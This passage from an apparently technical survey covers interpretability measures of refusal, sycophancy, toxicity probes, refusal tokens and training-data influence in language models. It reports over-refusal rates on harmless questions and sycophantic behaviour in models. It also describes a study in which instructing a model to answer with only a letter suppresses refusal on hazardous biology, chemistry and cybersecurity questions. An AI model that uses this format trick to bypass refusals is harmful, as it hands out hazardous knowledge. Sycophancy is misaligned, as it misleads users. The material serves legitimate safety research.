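The direction also helped in finding a smaller circuit. One search found connections before layer 15 that produce the coordinate, and a second found connections after layer 15 that affect the output. The combined circuit had 10,699 connections and recovered 86% of the refusal metric. A circuit found by searching directly from input to output needed 21,605 connections to recover about as much. With circuits of equal size, the model refused 91% of harmful prompts using the two-stage circuit and 52% using the direct one. However, the two-stage circuit passed on the whole state at layer 15, not just the coordinate.

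For sycophancy, the model received the same questions under two instructions, one to be sycophantic and one not to be. Its preference between two stored answers was measured as the average log-probability per token of the sycophantic answer minus that of the normal one. Changing the instruction shifted this preference by 0.40. Values from the non-sycophantic run were then substituted into the layer-20 state of the sycophantic run. Replacing the sycophancy coordinate removed 30% of the shift, replacing everything except the coordinate removed 49%, and replacing the complete state removed 81%. Attributing the shift to the coordinate would therefore leave out most of the instruction's effect.

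The 30% isn't directly comparable with the 94% for refusal, because the sycophancy test used a natural difference between instructions, while the refusal test repaired artificial damage. But the sycophancy result shows that a direction can control a behavior without explaining it. Steering against the same direction lowered a judge's sycophancy score from 80 to 39 out of 100. Another experiment found 50 connections whose removal lowered the score from 80 to 46, while removing random connections lowered it only to 72. These 50 account for only 9% of the difference in the coordinate between the two instructions, so an attribution to the coordinate would probably have missed most of them.

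*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) builds attribution graphs for the score of a linear probe instead of a logit. This method, called concept-targeted attribution, can explain how a model detects a concept that it doesn't express in its output. For example, a prompt may quote a toxic message from a harassment report, and the model may continue with the harmless word *removed*. A graph for that word's logit explains the continuation, while a graph for a toxicity probe's score explains how the model detected that the message was toxic.

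The probe's graph and the logit's graph contained different features. For toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, removing the features that appeared only in the probe's graph lowered the probe score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that appeared only in the logit's graph changed the next token every time but lowered the probe score by less than 1.

For truthfulness, the separation was weaker. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score from 42 to 30 and changed the next token in 25% of cases. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing them barely affected the truthfulness score. One of the most informative features in Gemma's truthfulness graphs responded to place names, probably because the probe's training data included false statements such as "The Capital of France is Berlin". A probe can therefore partly reflect the topics in its training data. Even a good truthfulness probe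 would explain only whether the model recognizes false statements, not whether it makes them.

Internal directions can also serve as targets for tracing behavior to training data. In the influence formula, *Concept Influence* replaces the loss on a test response with the coordinate $v \cdot h$, to avoid favoring training examples that merely share words with the response. The researchers fine-tuned models on mixtures of normal and misaligned examples, ranked the examples by influence, and retrained without the highest-ranked ones. A judge scored the new models for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. On all four datasets, removing examples ranked by the coordinate changed these scores more predictably than removing examples ranked by ordinary influence functions.

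A much faster version just takes the dot product of each training example's activations with $v$. It processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds instead of 1,170. It sometimes failed completely when the training data was unlike the test questions, as with incorrect solutions to math problems, but it worked well on a real collection of assistant conversations. Training on the 5% of those examples that it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score (67) as training on all of them, with an "evil" score of 0.8 instead of 2.3.

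### Making one token carry the behavior

Refusal is hard to express in logits when a model has many ways to begin a response. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) solved this by training a model on data in which every refusal starts with one special token and every other response starts with another. The trained model chooses between the two tokens before it writes anything else, and the difference between their logits measures this choice exactly.

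A user can also adjust how often such a model refuses by setting a threshold $T$ for the probability of the refusal token. If the two tokens have nearly all the probability, this is the same as requiring a logit difference above $\log\frac{T}{1-T}$. For example, a threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a logit difference of −2.2.

The token usually predicted the response. Of 1,048 responses that began with the refusal token, a judge model labeled 97% as refusals. Of 323 that began with the other token, it labeled 86% as answers. In many of the mismatches after a refusal token, the model was asked for a personal opinion, said it had none, and then gave general information. The judge may have mislabeled some of these, since most of the mistakes that Jain and colleagues found in its labels involved similarly qualified answers. The token's probability was a less reliable estimate of how often the model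 refuses, with a calibration error of 0.27.

Adding the tokens also changed the behavior. The model wrongly refused 13% of harmless borderline questions, compared with 18% for a model trained on the same data without the tokens. An explanation of the logit difference in the model with the tokens may therefore not apply to the model without them. Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refusal tokens for different kinds of request, which loses the linearity because the log odds of refusing then involve a log-sum-exp over five logits.

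A forced choice changes the question instead of the model, but this can remove the behavior the researcher wants to measure. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested two models on a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question with its four options, and several times without them. Even when a model refused the open question most of the time, it almost never refused the multiple-choice version, and it chose the correct letter about as often as on questions it never refused.

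The instruction to respond with only a letter was the main cause of the drop in refusals. On questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused in open form and answered correctly in multiple-choice form, the probability of a refusal opener was about 0.5 when the prompt listed the options without this instruction. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Telling the model only that the question was multiple-choice had much less effect. Results were similar for three wordings of the instruction and in Qwen3 8B.

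Epifantsev and colleagues also found evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing in Llama. When they switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the logits of the answer letters, the probability of a refusal opener rose only slightly, from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads had almost no effect. In Qwen, refusal didn't return at all.

A logit difference between two answer letters is exactly linear in this test, but it measures what the model knows rather than whether it would refuse to share it. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice scores. In the open-ended format, a first-token measure worked well for Llama. The token *I* began 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other responses.

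### Checking a substitute target

Before relying on a substitute, a researcher should compare it with judged behavior on prompts not used to choose it. Aamir and Bin Adil's direction for caving to pushback looked usable until they tested it on held-out questions. The new prompts should also be in the format users would write, because a substitute can agree with a judge on multiple-choice questions but not on open-ended ones.

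The substitute and the judge's score may agree on an unmodified model but not after an intervention. To check, the researcher can remove or steer many components, including random ones as a control, and see whether the two measures move together. A logit difference needs particular care because it has no upper limit. Arora and colleagues point out that very high recovery at some circuit sizes can offset poor recovery at others (180% and 20% average to 100%), so they also count how often the correct token still has the higher logit.

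The intervention should also have the expected effect when the model writes freely. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested steering vectors on open-ended responses after evaluating them on multiple-choice questions. The effect carried over for sycophancy, where the average score was 1.35 when steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steering toward it. For refusal, steering in either direction lowered the score, from 2.62 to 2.25 and 2.51. For hallucination, both directions raised the score, from 1.86 to about 2.08. Some of Llama 3.1's steered responses never ended, which can't happen when the model only chooses a letter.
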